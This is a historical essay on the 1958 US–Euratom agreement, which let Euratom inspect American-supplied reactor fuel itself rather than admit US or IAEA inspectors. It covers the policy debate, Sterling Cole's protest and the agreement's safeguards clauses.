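# The 1958 US–Euratom agreement: letting an allied bloc inspect itself

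## Nuclear exports, inspectors and Euratom before 1958

In 1958 the United States agreed to supply reactor fuel to Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose six members were Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany. Euratom's own inspectorate would check the material, and the United States would satisfy itself that the inspectorate worked, whereas American agreements of this kind normally gave Washington the right to send its own inspectors into the plants that received the fuel. Critics called the arrangement self-inspection. It set off a long dispute with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded a year earlier to do similar work worldwide. The agreement raised the question of whether a group of friendly states can check its own compliance well enough to satisfy anyone else. The same question arises for rules on AI chips, whose production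 depends on a handful of countries friendly to the United States.

### Why reactor fuel needs watching

Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The usual American reactors use fuel enriched to a few per cent, while a bomb needs about 90 per cent. Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent counts as low-enriched, and nobody can make a practical weapon from it without enriching it further. However, an exporter who ships low-enriched fuel has already done a good part of the enrichment a weapon would require.

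The other way to get material for a bomb is to make it in a reactor. As the fuel burns, some of its uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which a chemical plant can separate from the spent fuel in a step called reprocessing. The Nagasaki bomb held about six kilograms of plutonium. A country can therefore import fuel that is useless for weapons and have weapons material a few years later. For this reason the Statute of the IAEA, its founding treaty, puts plutonium and enriched uranium of every grade into a single category, special fissionable material. The American term, special nuclear material, covers much the same materials.

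Diversion is the movement of such material to a forbidden or undeclared use. Safeguards are the records, measurements and inspections that are supposed to reveal it, and their core is material accountancy. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20 and ships out 15. Its books should show 105. If an inspector measures 103, someone has to explain the missing two kilograms, which may be a measurement error, residue in the pipes or theft. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits. Scheinman (2005), in *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies*, compares the method to bank auditing. The two also share a weakness, since an auditor can find that the books are correct without learning whether they are complete. Iraq ran a large undeclared weapons programme while under IAEA safeguards, and it came to light only after the 1991 Gulf War. An inspector also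 cannot stop a diversion, only report it early enough for governments to act. Safeguards deter diversion through the fear of such a report.

### The standard American agreement

The United States did not at first trust inspection to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a US government study of 1946, concluded that safeguards alone would not be enough, and the Baruch Plan of the same year proposed international ownership of the whole nuclear industry instead. When that plan failed, the United States fell back on secrecy, but the Soviet Union and Britain still built bombs. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed Atoms for Peace, offering to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that accepted controls on its use. He wanted an international agency to run the scheme, but the Soviet Union hesitated, so in the autumn of 1954 the United States began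 signing agreements with individual countries.

Each deal took the form of an agreement for cooperation, the treaty that US law requires before nuclear material leaves the country. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga 2001) distinguishes two types. Agreements for research reactors covered unclassified information and, at first, fuel enriched to less than 20 per cent. Agreements for power reactors could include classified information and highly enriched fuel, and came with tighter controls. The customer typically had to keep records of the material and give American inspectors access to the records and the plants at any time. The United States also had a say in plant design, where spent fuel was reprocessed and any transfer to a third country. The penalty for a breach was mild, since the agreement simply ended and the material was returned. American officials saw little need for more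 because the customers were friendly countries.

According to Scheinman, the United States had such agreements with more than twenty states by the time the IAEA opened, and all but one gave it inspection rights. The total depends on what one counts, since a US government progress report in the nuclear archive of the rights group ICAAD lists 33 countries that had negotiated research-reactor agreements alone. "All but one" also needs two corrections. The exception, Euratom, has an agreement dating from 1958, after the IAEA's founding, and the first agreements that the United States, Britain and Canada made among themselves contained no inspection rights, as Ozga points out. Europeans noticed the omission. The norm that Washington later waived for Euratom had applied to its customers but never to its closest wartime partners.

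Nearly all the agreements with customers also allowed the United States to hand inspections over to an international agency once one existed, and from 1962 it did so, country by country. American inspection was thus always meant to be temporary, but it was not settled who would take it over.

The American right was worth less in practice than its wording suggests. Until at least 1956 the agreements barely controlled plutonium that a customer produced by placing its own uranium in an American-supplied reactor. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) supplied the fuel and ran the safeguards. In December 1955 an AEC task force concluded that the government, in its rush to win customers from Soviet and British competitors, had given little or no thought to diversion from power reactors. In 1958 the AEC dropped the 20 per cent ceiling on enrichment, partly because British exporters had none, and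 allowed fuel of up to 90 per cent enrichment for certain reactors. The U.S. Department of State's *Briefing Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, written for a congressional hearing in June 1960, held that the unilateral safeguards had "very little validity in fact", because the United States was unable or unwilling to police them. The department was defending its own support for Euratom and had reason to disparage the alternative, but the AEC's task force had no such motive, and its finding supports the same conclusion.

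### The IAEA

A conference in New York approved the IAEA Statute on 23 October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957 (IAEA 2013). Article XII entitles the agency to examine the design of a plant, require operating records and send in inspectors, who may enter any site and see any data "at all times" and may question anyone whose job involves the safeguarded material. Inspectors report any breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board must then inform all member states and the United Nations Security Council, and may cut off assistance.

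According to Fischer's *History of the IAEA*, American negotiators modelled the wording on the safeguards in their own bilateral agreements, so that an IAEA inspector would have roughly the powers an American one already had.

Article XII did not let the agency inspect a plant merely because its owner's country had joined. Under Article III the agency could apply safeguards to projects it assisted, to deals between states if the parties asked, or to a state's own activities if that state asked. India, which resisted the whole scheme, obtained a phrase confining the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement". The Board held 25 meetings on whether to recruit the first staff for the safeguards division. Fischer writes elsewhere that in 1957 the agency had no safeguards and nothing to safeguard. In 1958 it had still not hired inspectors it could have sent to European plants.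 The first material came under IAEA safeguards only in 1959, when they were applied to three tons of natural uranium that Canada sold to Japan.

### Euratom

Euratom grew out of the same movement for European unity that produced the Common Market. In June 1955 the foreign ministers of the six countries met at Messina in Sicily and picked nuclear energy as one field for integration. A committee under the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak, worked out the terms. The French diplomat Jean Monnet, the project's most persistent advocate, wanted a community that would own all the fissile material in the six countries and use it for peaceful purposes only.

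Much of the negotiation was about West Germany. It had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil, but it had the strongest industry on the continent. Its neighbours wanted that industry in a shared organisation, which German industrialists opposed. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Paris, October 25, 1955* (1955) records Monnet complaining to John Foster Dulles, the American Secretary of State, that the industrialists wanted the field to themselves and that Germans increasingly expected a better bargain from a bilateral deal. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the AEC, undercut that hope the following spring. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Paris, April 28, 1956* (1956) records him saying that in the near future the United States would probably make more material and information available through Euratom than bilaterally.

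France was the harder case, because it wanted controls on Germany but not on itself. On 31 January 1956 the prime minister, Guy Mollet, backed Monnet's plan and renounced a French bomb, but France abandoned that position within the year. The Spaak committee's report of April 1956 no longer required members to give up nuclear weapons, and France later offered not to build a device for four years, provided that every member except West Germany could continue weapons research during that time. Ozga records a Dutch warning that a military programme outside Euratom would "break down the whole conception of control". The other governments still gave way, because there would have been no treaty without France. According to a US embassy report in the National Security Archive, French politicians were now almost unanimously in favour of producing weapons, and the ambassador believed that Mollet no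 longer stood by his promise to prevent it.

A note of 21 December by the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (1956) is unusually frank about what Paris expected to gain from the Euratom treaty. It asserted that the treaty left France free "in law and in fact" to act as it saw fit on weapons, while Euratom's monopoly on supply would keep Germany from developing nuclear power outside its partners' supervision, for instance by dealing directly with the United States. The note also reported a belief, held "rightly or wrongly" in France and among some of its partners, that if Euratom copied the IAEA's controls, the Americans would sell it fuel and let Euratom staff carry out inspections in place of their own. This idea was therefore circulating in Paris some eighteen months before Washington agreed to it, and it had already shaped the treaty. The note found the resulting controls odd, since equal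 partners would not normally devise them when one of them reserved the right to make bombs.

The six founding states signed the Euratom treaty on 25 March 1957, and it took effect on 1 January 1958. Gunnar Skogmar, who has studied the bargaining between Washington, Paris and Bonn, concludes that in the long run Euratom mattered more as a way to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons than as a step in European integration.

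### "Self-inspection" and its two audiences

On paper, Euratom inspectors had much the same right of access as IAEA inspectors. With American encouragement, Euratom's six member states had copied the access clause in Article XII of the IAEA Statute into their own treaty almost word for word. But Euratom's inspectors worked for the bloc they inspected, which drew immediate objections, according to a case study published by the London think tank ODI.

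Euratom's inspectors work for the Euratom Commission, the community's executive, and deal directly with the companies and laboratories that run the plants. The term "self-inspection" is therefore not literally accurate, because no Euratom government inspects itself. Kilb (2015), *Nuclear safeguards in the European Atomic Energy Community (EURATOM)*, a Euratom official's account, emphasises this supranational character. Member states have given the Commission legal powers that a classic international organisation such as the IAEA lacks. However, a French engineering reference work, Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Inspections*, maintains that France itself is inspected in a European Commission or IAEA inspection, even when the site belongs to a private manufacturer.

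The critics' complaint still holds despite the legal point, because it concerns the bloc as a whole. If one member hid plutonium from the other five, inspectors who answered to all six would have every reason to find it, and France in particular had wanted the system in order to watch Germany. But if all six preferred not to know, or agreed to protect a common industry from embarrassment, the inspectors would answer to the very governments with something to hide. Their organisation also existed chiefly to promote nuclear power, as Ozga stresses, although the IAEA too had both to promote it and to inspect it. The label is a fair enough description of how the six stand towards everyone else, though it misdescribes how Euratom treats any single member.

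Whether that matters depends on whom the inspection has to satisfy. One is the supplier, here the United States, which wants to know that its fuel is not ending up in bombs. A supplier has its own ways of finding out. It can write conditions into the contract, ask questions in confidence and stop deliveries if the answers are poor, and an ally usually knows a good deal about the customer already.

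The Soviet Union, a rival outside the bloc, sold Euratom nothing and so had no contract to invoke. Euratom's inspections could reassure it only if it trusted the inspectors, which it did not. In 1958, when the IAEA's Board discussed inviting Euratom to send an observer to a conference, the Soviet side replied that "no argument could cancel the military character of EURATOM", but it lost the vote by 15 to 3. Ozga adds that Euratom's secrecy about its inspections deepened the suspicion and that Euratom made no effort to dispel it.

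Moscow had its own interests at stake. In these years it was slowing the IAEA's safeguards, and nine days before the six signed their treaty it had proposed a rival scheme for all-European nuclear cooperation that would have let it see into Western programmes. But its charge had a basis in fact, since one of the six was openly keeping its right to build nuclear weapons and the treaty exempted material for defence from Euratom's controls.

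## Why Washington gave up its own inspectors

American officials knew about the French exemption when they met Euratom's representatives in the spring of 1958, but they still gave up their right to inspect. The decision took about five months. Enough letters and memoranda survive to follow the argument between the State Department and the AEC, and the protest from the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna that interrupted it.

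### The question in February

*Letter From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for European Affairs (Jandrey)*, dated 11 February 1958, six weeks after the Euratom treaty took effect, explained the State Department's thinking to Walworth Barbour, a senior diplomat at the American embassy in London. Most of the letter concerned European unity. Jandrey thought Euratom had to show "conclusively and soon" that it could carry through a large nuclear programme. The United States would help by dealing with the Community rather than the member governments wherever it had a choice. He expected friction, because the national atomic energy officials preferred their bilateral agreements. He also mentioned confidential commitments to the six countries. In line with these, he foresaw an agreement broader than their existing ones and perhaps on more liberal terms.

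Jandrey turned to inspection last. He wrote that the Six had left little doubt that they wanted the same treatment as Britain. Like Canada, Britain gave a guarantee that American inspectors did not verify. He said the US government would soon have to decide whether to insist on its inspection rights or whether a more liberal arrangement was "not only inevitable but desirable". The State Department had not yet pressed the issue with the AEC, and he told Barbour to keep it from the British.

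The Six had a weaker case than Britain and Canada for avoiding American inspection. Both countries had worked with the United States on the wartime bomb. Britain now had its own weapons and enrichment plant, so an inspector counting American fuel there would have prevented very little, and Canada was selling uranium to the American weapons programme. In 1958 none of the Six had a bomb, but France was working on one, which is the kind of situation inspection is meant for. Still, the Europeans were right that American practice depended at least as much on a country's status as on the risk it posed. According to Ozga, Monnet had called it "intolerable" in July 1956 that Europe should submit to control while the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and Britain did not.

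Robert Schaetzel, who worked for the Secretary of State's special assistant on atomic energy, drafted Jandrey's letter. In January, *Memorandum by Robert Schaetzel to Max Kohnstamm* (Schaetzel, 1958) had already supplied points about the coming agreement for presentation to the Euratom Commission. Kohnstamm, a close associate of Monnet, went on to lead Euratom's delegation in the talks. Schaetzel also drafted the letter of 23 May in which Dulles made the department's case to the AEC, according to the source notes in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1958–1960*. Because Schaetzel drafted both of the main State documents on the decision, they should not count as independent evidence of what Euratom would or would not accept.

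### The talks and the AEC's reluctance

The AEC supported the programme itself. On 28 January its chairman, Strauss, had joined the acting Secretary of State, Christian Herter, in recommending it to the president. In *Message from President Dwight D. Eisenhower to Congress*, Eisenhower (1958) later proposed about six large reactors of proven American types, to be running in Europe by 1963 with a combined output of about a million kilowatts. Reactors with that combined output make roughly 200 kilograms of plutonium a year. That is more than thirty times the amount in the Nagasaki bomb, though plutonium from power reactors is usually less suitable for weapons.

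Officials from the AEC, the State Department and Euratom's staff negotiated for about two months. They took up controls early. The Wilson Center's *Note on Control by the Joint US-Euratom Working Party* (1958) dates from April, and the draft memorandum of 6 May, catalogued by the Fondation Jean Monnet as *The attached Draft Memorandum* (1958), already had an attachment headed "Principles for establishing safeguards and control system". *The Establishment of Euratom and the Problem of Nuclear Safeguards* (Lekarenko, 2019), which draws on declassified American records, calls safeguards the main obstacle to the agreement. The AEC wanted American or international inspection.

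Washington had two reasons not to accept Euratom's inspectors in place of its own. Doing so would abandon the principle that someone outside the buyer's control checks American exports. Japan and other customers would also ask for the same terms, which would be awkward because Washington was then negotiating a power-reactor agreement with Tokyo. But Ozga found that by the middle of May the AEC's own negotiators had concluded that Euratom would end the talks rather than give inspection rights to the United States or the IAEA.

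The commissioners were giving the papers their final consideration when Dulles wrote to Strauss on 23 May, in *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles*. He said two months of discussion indicated that Euratom would break off the talks if the United States insisted on American inspection. The Community needed "a status of equality" and could not accept outside inspection, at least until the major powers did so too. Dulles also argued that accepting Euratom's responsibility would encourage the Community to build a thorough system of accounts and controls. He said American help in setting up that system, together with the right to make sure it worked, would give Washington the assurance it needed.

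### Would Euratom have walked out?

Nobody tested the threat, but Euratom did have an alternative in Britain, which was selling reactors that ran on natural uranium. Euratom's officials met British representatives in June and signed an agreement with Britain the following February. American planners worried about this competition. In the summer of 1958, the AEC and the State Department wrote a joint report for the National Security Council, which Lay circulated in *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*. They acknowledged that other countries might hesitate to commit to reactors whose enriched fuel only the United States could supply.

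Members of the Six had already accepted American inspectors in their own bilateral agreements. If the talks with Euratom had collapsed, those agreements would have stayed in force, American fuel could still have gone to Europe under the old conditions, and the national officials who disliked Euratom would have been pleased. The Community itself would have suffered most, since it was five months old and needed a large project to justify its existence. This weakness gave Euratom leverage, because it could threaten to harm itself by letting the talks fail, and the State Department cared more about its success than about keeping American inspectors.

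Washington had also given itself a deadline. Dulles wanted the programme before Congress in time for legislation "prior to summer adjournment", and the first plants were supposed to be running within five years. This hurry, and the goodwill Washington had expressed towards Euratom, probably weakened its bargaining position. The State Department was not pressing very hard for better terms either. In the 1960 briefing paper for its congressional witnesses, it recorded that it had advocated "from the beginning" accepting Euratom's system in place of American safeguards. Because the department had been leaning that way since before the talks opened, the danger of a walk-out, however real, mattered mostly as an argument for persuading the AEC.

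Equality was a more serious argument. Equal treatment within the Community made control of West Germany acceptable to the Germans, but American inspectors could have preserved that by visiting all six countries. Their inspections would, however, have put the Six on an unequal footing with the established nuclear powers. Jandrey had seen this in February, when he described the Six as wanting an atomic complex comparable to those of the United States and the Soviet Union. Dulles's proviso about the major powers suggests the same concern. The Europeans objected less to inspection than to being inspected by people who would not open their own plants, and neither Washington nor Moscow was about to open theirs.

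### Soviet inspectors and commercial secrets

Dulles had a different argument against IAEA inspection. He thought it "a political impossibility" for Euratom to open a crucial part of six allied economies to teams that, the Europeans argued, would include Soviet and East European personnel. Kohnstamm told American officials more bluntly on 9 June that IAEA inspection would invite "into the heart of Europe" neighbours "whom neither of us trust".

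This fear was reasonable in 1958, but it has limits as an explanation. Washington was giving up its own right to inspect, and the fear did not concern American inspectors. The IAEA Statute also required the agency to consult a country before designating inspectors for it, so the Six could have objected to individuals. But rejecting every East European would have given Moscow a new grievance and made the agency look like a Western club. The agency had no inspectors to send at the time, so both sides were arguing about the future.

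Commercial secrecy, by contrast, was mainly an argument against American inspectors. According to Ozga, Euratom pressed Washington to accept its safeguards partly so that European firms would not have to show their processes to American officials. AEC inspectors worked for the same organisation that was developing the reactors American companies hoped to sell. The worry seems exaggerated for the power stations in the joint programme, which were American designs that had little to teach the AEC. It makes more sense for fuel factories and reprocessing plants, where American material would pass through European equipment.

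### What the State Department and the AEC hoped to gain

Both sides wanted the reactors built. According to the report that Lay circulated, no country had announced a new sale of a power reactor abroad in the first half of 1958. Coal and oil were cheap in the United States, so nuclear electricity would be economical in Europe first, and the AEC considered plants built there the least expensive way for the US government to improve the technology. In April the president of Westinghouse had written to Strauss and Eisenhower to complain that Britain was subsidising its reactors and that his company would need help to compete on the continent. The two delegations discussed hardware while they were settling the control principles. CVCE's *The causes of the failure* includes a letter of 8 May in which Kohnstamm asked the AEC's deputy general manager what types of reactor the programme would use.

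The AEC was thus defending inspection against a deal that it badly wanted for other reasons. It also had a security motive for the sale, because the United States opposed an independent European enrichment plant, which could have made weapons material outside American control. Ozga explains that Washington made such a plant less attractive by offering low-enriched fuel at reduced prices. A supplier who gave up some inspection rights to keep the customer might therefore have more influence over bomb material than one who insisted on them and lost the sale. This reasoning is sound within limits, but it did not stop France from pursuing enrichment. France reportedly had a pilot plant running by December 1957 and later built a full-scale one for its weapons programme.

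The U.S. Department of State also saw little to lose in giving up the right to inspect. Its 1960 briefing paper shows that it thought the right nearly worthless without policing that the United States would not do. The joint report from 1958 gives a more favourable account of the AEC, whose teams had by then inspected the start-up and early operation of the six American-built reactors in use abroad and met no difficulties. It nevertheless calls recruiting and training enough people for a worldwide system "a formidable problem". A few teams could visit six reactors, but the Euratom programme alone would have doubled the number, and each new plant would have been a power station with a large stock of fuel.

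The department's argument is odd, though, because it treats the government's own right to inspect as worthless on the ground that the government might not use it. The United States could have hired more inspectors, and even a seldom-used right allows an exporter to go and look when it becomes suspicious. The argument shows that Washington was giving up less than the treaties suggested, but the right still had some value.

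The policy of European unity lay behind all this, and the historian John Krige sees unity and the control of nuclear weapons as parts of one policy. In *The Peaceful Atom as Political Weapon*, Krige (2008) describes how the State Department used America's nuclear lead to divert French and West German resources into a civilian programme under a supranational body. In the later *The United States and the Promotion of Euratom, 1955–56*, Krige (2016) calls integration an instrument of non-proliferation. If he is right, officials who chose Euratom over inspectors expected the institution to do some of the controlling, by tying up scientists, money and fuel in a shared civilian project and by letting each member see what its neighbours were doing. They therefore did not think they were sacrificing control for diplomacy.

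This explains the documents better than a simple trade of security for friendship would. The policy did not, however, stop France from testing a bomb in February 1960. In a roundtable on Krige's book for H-Diplo, a network of diplomatic historians, Alex Wellerstein was more doubtful than Krige that the policy had worked, and read the book as a demonstration of the policy's limits.

### Cole's protest

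The arrangement's fiercest opponent was Sterling Cole, the American who served in Vienna as the IAEA's first Director General. Cole was a former Republican congressman who had chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. He wrote to Strauss on 12 May and to Eisenhower on 15 May, and telegraphed Strauss again on 29 May.

Cole believed that the IAEA should safeguard whatever the United States supplied to Euratom. He thought the agency existed to bring all fissionable material eventually under one system, and its principal sponsor was about to place the largest Western market outside that system. In Ozga's account of the letter, he also complained that the United States had sorted nations into those it trusted, those it trusted more and those it did not trust at all. He warned that other regions would follow the example and that someone would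 soon demand a "Latinatom". The AEC had the same fear about Japan, but regional bodies would hurt the IAEA more because each would take a whole group of countries out of the agency's system.

Dulles attributed Cole's position to his "special interest", and Cole did have one, since inspecting Euratom's plants would have given his agency a great deal of work. But Robert McKinney, a former American representative to the IAEA who did not run the agency, also thought that support for Euratom undermined it. The practical objection to Cole's position was that the IAEA could not take on the work. This was true but circular, because the agency had little reason to hire inspectors until it had plants to inspect, and the Euratom programme was the most likely source of such plants.

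In their report to the National Security Council, the State Department and the AEC judged the arrangement "entirely adequate" and IAEA inspection "politically infeasible at this time". They pointed out that the United States would receive every guarantee the Atomic Energy Act required. That was correct, because the Act, which Cole had helped to pass, required a guarantee from the buyer but did not require inspectors to verify it. They did not really contradict Cole's complaint about the grading of nations, since they justified the special arrangement by the Six's close ties to the United States through NATO and by traditional American support for European unity. They also expected criticism from countries whose agreements had different terms.

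Cole did obtain some changes to the text. According to the same report, his discussions with the Americans led Euratom to make two commitments. The IAEA would have the first option to buy any plutonium or similar material that the American-fuelled reactors produced beyond Euratom's own peaceful needs. Euratom would also consult the agency and exchange experience with it, aiming for a "reasonably compatible" safeguards system. Euratom also agreed to discuss with the United States whether the IAEA should take over once it had an international system in place.

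These were modest gains. American and European planners both expected to recycle plutonium as reactor fuel, so there might never be a surplus for the agency to buy. The phrase "reasonably compatible" left Euratom free to keep its own methods, and the promise to discuss a transfer did not require one. None of the concessions would bring an IAEA inspector into a European plant, but they gave Washington something to cite when it said it still supported the agency.

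### The dispute becomes public

On 8 June John Finney reported in the *New York Times* that the AEC had raised objections to the accord, and the paper ran a second story the next day. The news broke at an awkward time, between the two dates on the memorandum of understanding that launched the joint programme, 29 May for Brussels and 12 June for Washington.

One reader was Bernard Baruch, namesake of the 1946 Baruch Plan. He wrote to Eisenhower on 9 June, asking for reassurance that Euratom would not be allowed to inspect itself. Eisenhower replied on 13 June, the day after the memorandum's Washington date, so his reply came too late to alter the settlement.

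The AEC's objections may have had more effect. On 9 and 10 June American and Euratom officials discussed an exchange of letters to interpret the safeguards language. In the resulting letters, the two sides recognised that the text provided for verification of the system's effectiveness "by mutually approved scientific methods". The AEC seems to have consented in return for this provision. The dates fit, and the AEC had been reluctant to lose verification, though I know of no document that states the bargain explicitly. The concession was small, since either side could refuse to approve a method.

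When Eisenhower sent the agreement to Congress on 23 June, he stressed its urgency and reaffirmed his support for the IAEA, but did not mention who would inspect the fuel. According to the State Department's 1960 briefing paper, the Joint Committee raised no question about safeguards during its long consideration of the programme. The subject almost certainly came up, because Douglas Dillon of the State Department had prepared testimony on the safeguards arrangements for 9 July 1958. The committee probably heard the explanation and did not contest it.

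### How far trust explains the outcome

Washington offered Euratom terms that it had not offered to individual states, because it wanted the new Community to succeed and because the Community's representatives refused anything less. Trust in allies does not explain the concession by itself. Denmark, Portugal and Turkey belonged to NATO, yet they had signed agreements with the usual inspection clause. Members of the Six had done the same before 1958, when they were no less allied to the United States than afterwards.

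American officials also did not trust the Six equally or completely. In his February letter, Jandrey had cited the contrast between France and Germany in political stability and economic strength as a reason to bind them into common institutions. A British diplomat in Washington described the countries as "worthy of trust", but the Americans relied on the members, and the French above all, to watch the Germans.

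Washington's confidence in the arrangement also came partly from a mistaken idea of what Euratom's inspectors would be able to visit. An American background paper of March 1957 assumed that the Community would control material until a member withdrew it to make weapons, and would therefore know the general scope of any weapons programme. France read the treaty differently and later kept Euratom's inspectors out of its defence plants.

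European distrust of the United States also played a part. Ozga links the softer American position to the need to placate NATO members that had no nuclear weapons, had no control over the American weapons stationed in Europe, and doubted the American guarantee to defend them against the Soviet Union. A demand for American inspectors in their civilian plants would have been another reminder of their subordinate position in the alliance.

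The French crisis mattered mainly because it made delay look dangerous. The Gaillard government had fallen in April over North Africa, and its successor, which took office under Pierre Pflimlin on 14 May, soon faced calls for an emergency government under Charles de Gaulle. The AEC asked how this would affect the programme. Dulles replied that the United States had to assume France would honour its treaties, and that the turmoil only showed how much Europe needed a larger political framework. He was treating the crisis as a reason to hurry. It cannot have produced the concession, since the department had been leaning towards it in February and the control principles had been written down by 6 May. The memorandum's Brussels date is 29 May. Three days later the National Assembly voted in de Gaulle, who had little liking for supranational institutions.

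## What the agreement put in place of US inspection

The memorandum of understanding described the joint programme but left the binding terms to later documents. Under the Atomic Energy Act, Congress had to approve an international arrangement with a group of nations before the AEC could conclude an agreement for cooperation with that group. The United States and Euratom therefore first signed a framework agreement, in Brussels on 29 May 1958 and in Washington on 18 June, in which they agreed in principle to cooperate. The memorandum also carries the Brussels date of 29 May. The agreement for cooperation, which contains the safeguards clauses, followed on 8 November.

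### From the framework agreement to the final text

*Agreement for Cooperation with Euratom* (1959), the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's record of hearings held that January, reports that Congress approved the framework agreement on 20 August 1958 and that it took effect a week later. The agreement for cooperation had to remain before the committee for thirty days. It entered into force on 18 February 1959 for a term of twenty-five years.

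The Euratom Cooperation Act came between the two and gave the AEC authority to carry out its side of the programme. The AEC dates Eisenhower's signature to 28 August, while *U.S.-Euratom Legislation Signed by President* (1958), an article in the European Community's American bulletin, dates it to 29 August. The Act authorised the sale or lease of 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and one kilogram of plutonium. It also provided $3 million for the first year of joint research and allowed the AEC to guarantee the cost and durability of the reactor fuel, up to a total of $90 million. The House passed the Act unanimously. The only senator to vote against it, Henry Dworshak of Idaho, objected to the spending.

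Congress made its changes on similar grounds. The AEC's list of changes between the June draft and the text signed in November covers reactor types, deadlines, security for the American loan, payment for fuel, reprocessing, plutonium purchases and the fuel guarantees, but not safeguards. The safeguards clauses follow almost word for word the May text in the Department of State Bulletin's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Joint Nuclear Power Program* (1958). Congress thus did not amend the wording that the AEC had reluctantly accepted in the spring.

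Congress improved the American position as a creditor. The United States was going to sell the first load of fuel on credit, and the Act required the equivalent of a first lien, a prior claim on the uranium until Euratom had paid for it. The final agreement therefore obliges Euratom to return enriched uranium if it defaults. It does not require a return if Euratom breaks its promise to use the fuel peacefully, although the standard American agreements provided for the return of material after a breach.

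### The quantities

The 30,000 kilograms was a net figure. Uranium-235 that Euratom sent back to the United States, or passed to another country with American consent, did not count against it, so total deliveries could be larger. The supply was meant to last twenty years, with about 9,000 kilograms needed at the start. In fuel enriched to 3 per cent, 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 comes to 1,000 tonnes of uranium.

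This was a huge amount for 1958. According to the report that Lay circulated, the new power-reactor agreement with Japan allowed 2,700 kilograms over ten years, and the United States had offered the IAEA 5,000 kilograms for all its members, plus enough to match the 70 kilograms offered by the Soviet Union and Britain. The United States was therefore promising Euratom, which would inspect itself, about six times as much as it had offered the IAEA, which it had founded to carry out inspections worldwide.

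Fuel for the power stations could be enriched to 20 per cent at most. For research and test reactors, the AEC could choose to go up to its new ceiling of 90 per cent, provided that no reactor needed more than eight kilograms of uranium-235 to run.

Plutonium raised the bigger problem. If the IAEA did not take up its first option on the Community's surplus, the United States was prepared to buy it, and the Act let the AEC acquire up to 4,100 kilograms, for peaceful use only. That ceiling was about 512 times the eight kilograms that the IAEA later set as a "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly enough to make a first bomb. The ceiling applied only to US purchases, so the reactors might produce more, and the American commitment to buy lasted no more than ten years for each reactor. Plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years, but the agreement has no clause that keeps Euratom's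 guarantees in force after the agreement's twenty-five-year term.

### What Euratom guaranteed

In Article XI of the *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* (1958), Euratom, rather than its member governments, gave the United States four guarantees.

Euratom promised not to use anything transferred under the agreement for atomic weapons, for research on them, or for "any other military purpose". The last phrase barred American fuel from warship reactors, which mattered because France's new five-year plan included prototype reactors for marine propulsion.

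Euratom promised that nothing supplied under the agreement would pass to unauthorised persons or leave the Community's control unless the United States agreed and the recipient had its own agreement for cooperation with the United States. Transfers within the Community needed no American consent, so once the fuel was in Europe, Euratom could distribute it to authorised users in any of the six member countries, including France.

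The agreement's ban on military use was as broad as any supplier could ask. It extended to any nuclear material "utilized in, recovered from, or produced" with American materials or equipment, including the plutonium in spent fuel and European uranium burned in an American-supplied reactor. The early American agreements had barely controlled such uranium.

The fourth guarantee was that the Community would set up and maintain a "mutually satisfactory" system of safeguards to back up the other three.

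All of these obligations were tied to the American material and equipment, not to a country's nuclear industry as a whole. France had a plutonium separation plant, reported complete in May 1958, and Article XI did not prevent it from making weapons material there out of French uranium from French reactors. American fuel could even help indirectly, since using it in a power station left more French uranium for other uses. A standard American agreement had the same gap, which American inspectors would not have closed.

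### What the United States kept

Article XII made Euratom responsible for establishing and running the safeguards system, which had to give "maximum assurance" of peaceful use. The United States received weaker rights in place of inspection.

The United States would help Euratom build the system and then help operate it. According to the agreement, Euratom had asked for this help, which spared the Community the appearance of being supervised. Assistance can also be a good source of information, because an American specialist who helps write the accounting rules knows their weak points. But help depends on an invitation, and an organisation needs less of it as it gains experience.

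The two sides would also hold "frequent consultations and exchanges of visits", to assure each other that the system worked and to keep their standards of accounting for material "reasonably comparable". The text does not specify how often visits should take place or where visitors may go, so a visit to Euratom's offices in Brussels would satisfy it as well as a visit to a reactor. The wording is reciprocal, so Euratom's staff could visit the Americans on the same terms. This gave the Europeans the equality they had demanded, although nearly all the fuel would go from the United States to Europe.

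The strongest American right is in the last paragraph of the article, under which the cooperative programme would continue only if Euratom maintained a "mutually satisfactory and effective" system in line with the agreed principles. The State Department and the AEC read this as a right to terminate. In one way it gave Washington more than an inspection right would have, because the United States did not have to prove that anyone had diverted anything. If it was not satisfied, the system was not mutually satisfactory. The agreement provides for no arbitrator, notice period or standard of proof.

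Stopping the programme over a doubtful inspection report would have left power stations without fuel, harmed the American companies that had built them and put at risk a loan of up to $135 million from the US government. The threat to stop it was believable for a grave breach, but much less so for the problems a supplier is more likely to meet, such as sloppy bookkeeping or a refusal to let visitors see a particular plant. By giving up inspection, the United States lost a way to look into small doubts without threatening the whole programme.

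Article XII also repeats the promise Cole had obtained of a "reasonably compatible" system. Under the article, the two sides would consult from time to time on whether to ask the IAEA for help with safeguards or with health and safety.

### The five principles of Annex B

Annex B lists what the Euratom Commission had to do:

- Examine and approve the design of equipment and plants, to make sure that they served no military purpose and that safeguards could work there. This applied to anything supplied under the agreement, and to any plant that handled American nuclear material or the plutonium made from it.
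- Require operators to keep records that accounted for the material.
- Require progress reports from the projects concerned.
- Require operators to deposit in Euratom's own stores any special nuclear material that was not in current peaceful use.
- Set up an inspection organisation with access "at all times" to the places, data and people it needed to account for the material and check compliance. The inspectors also had to make independent measurements.

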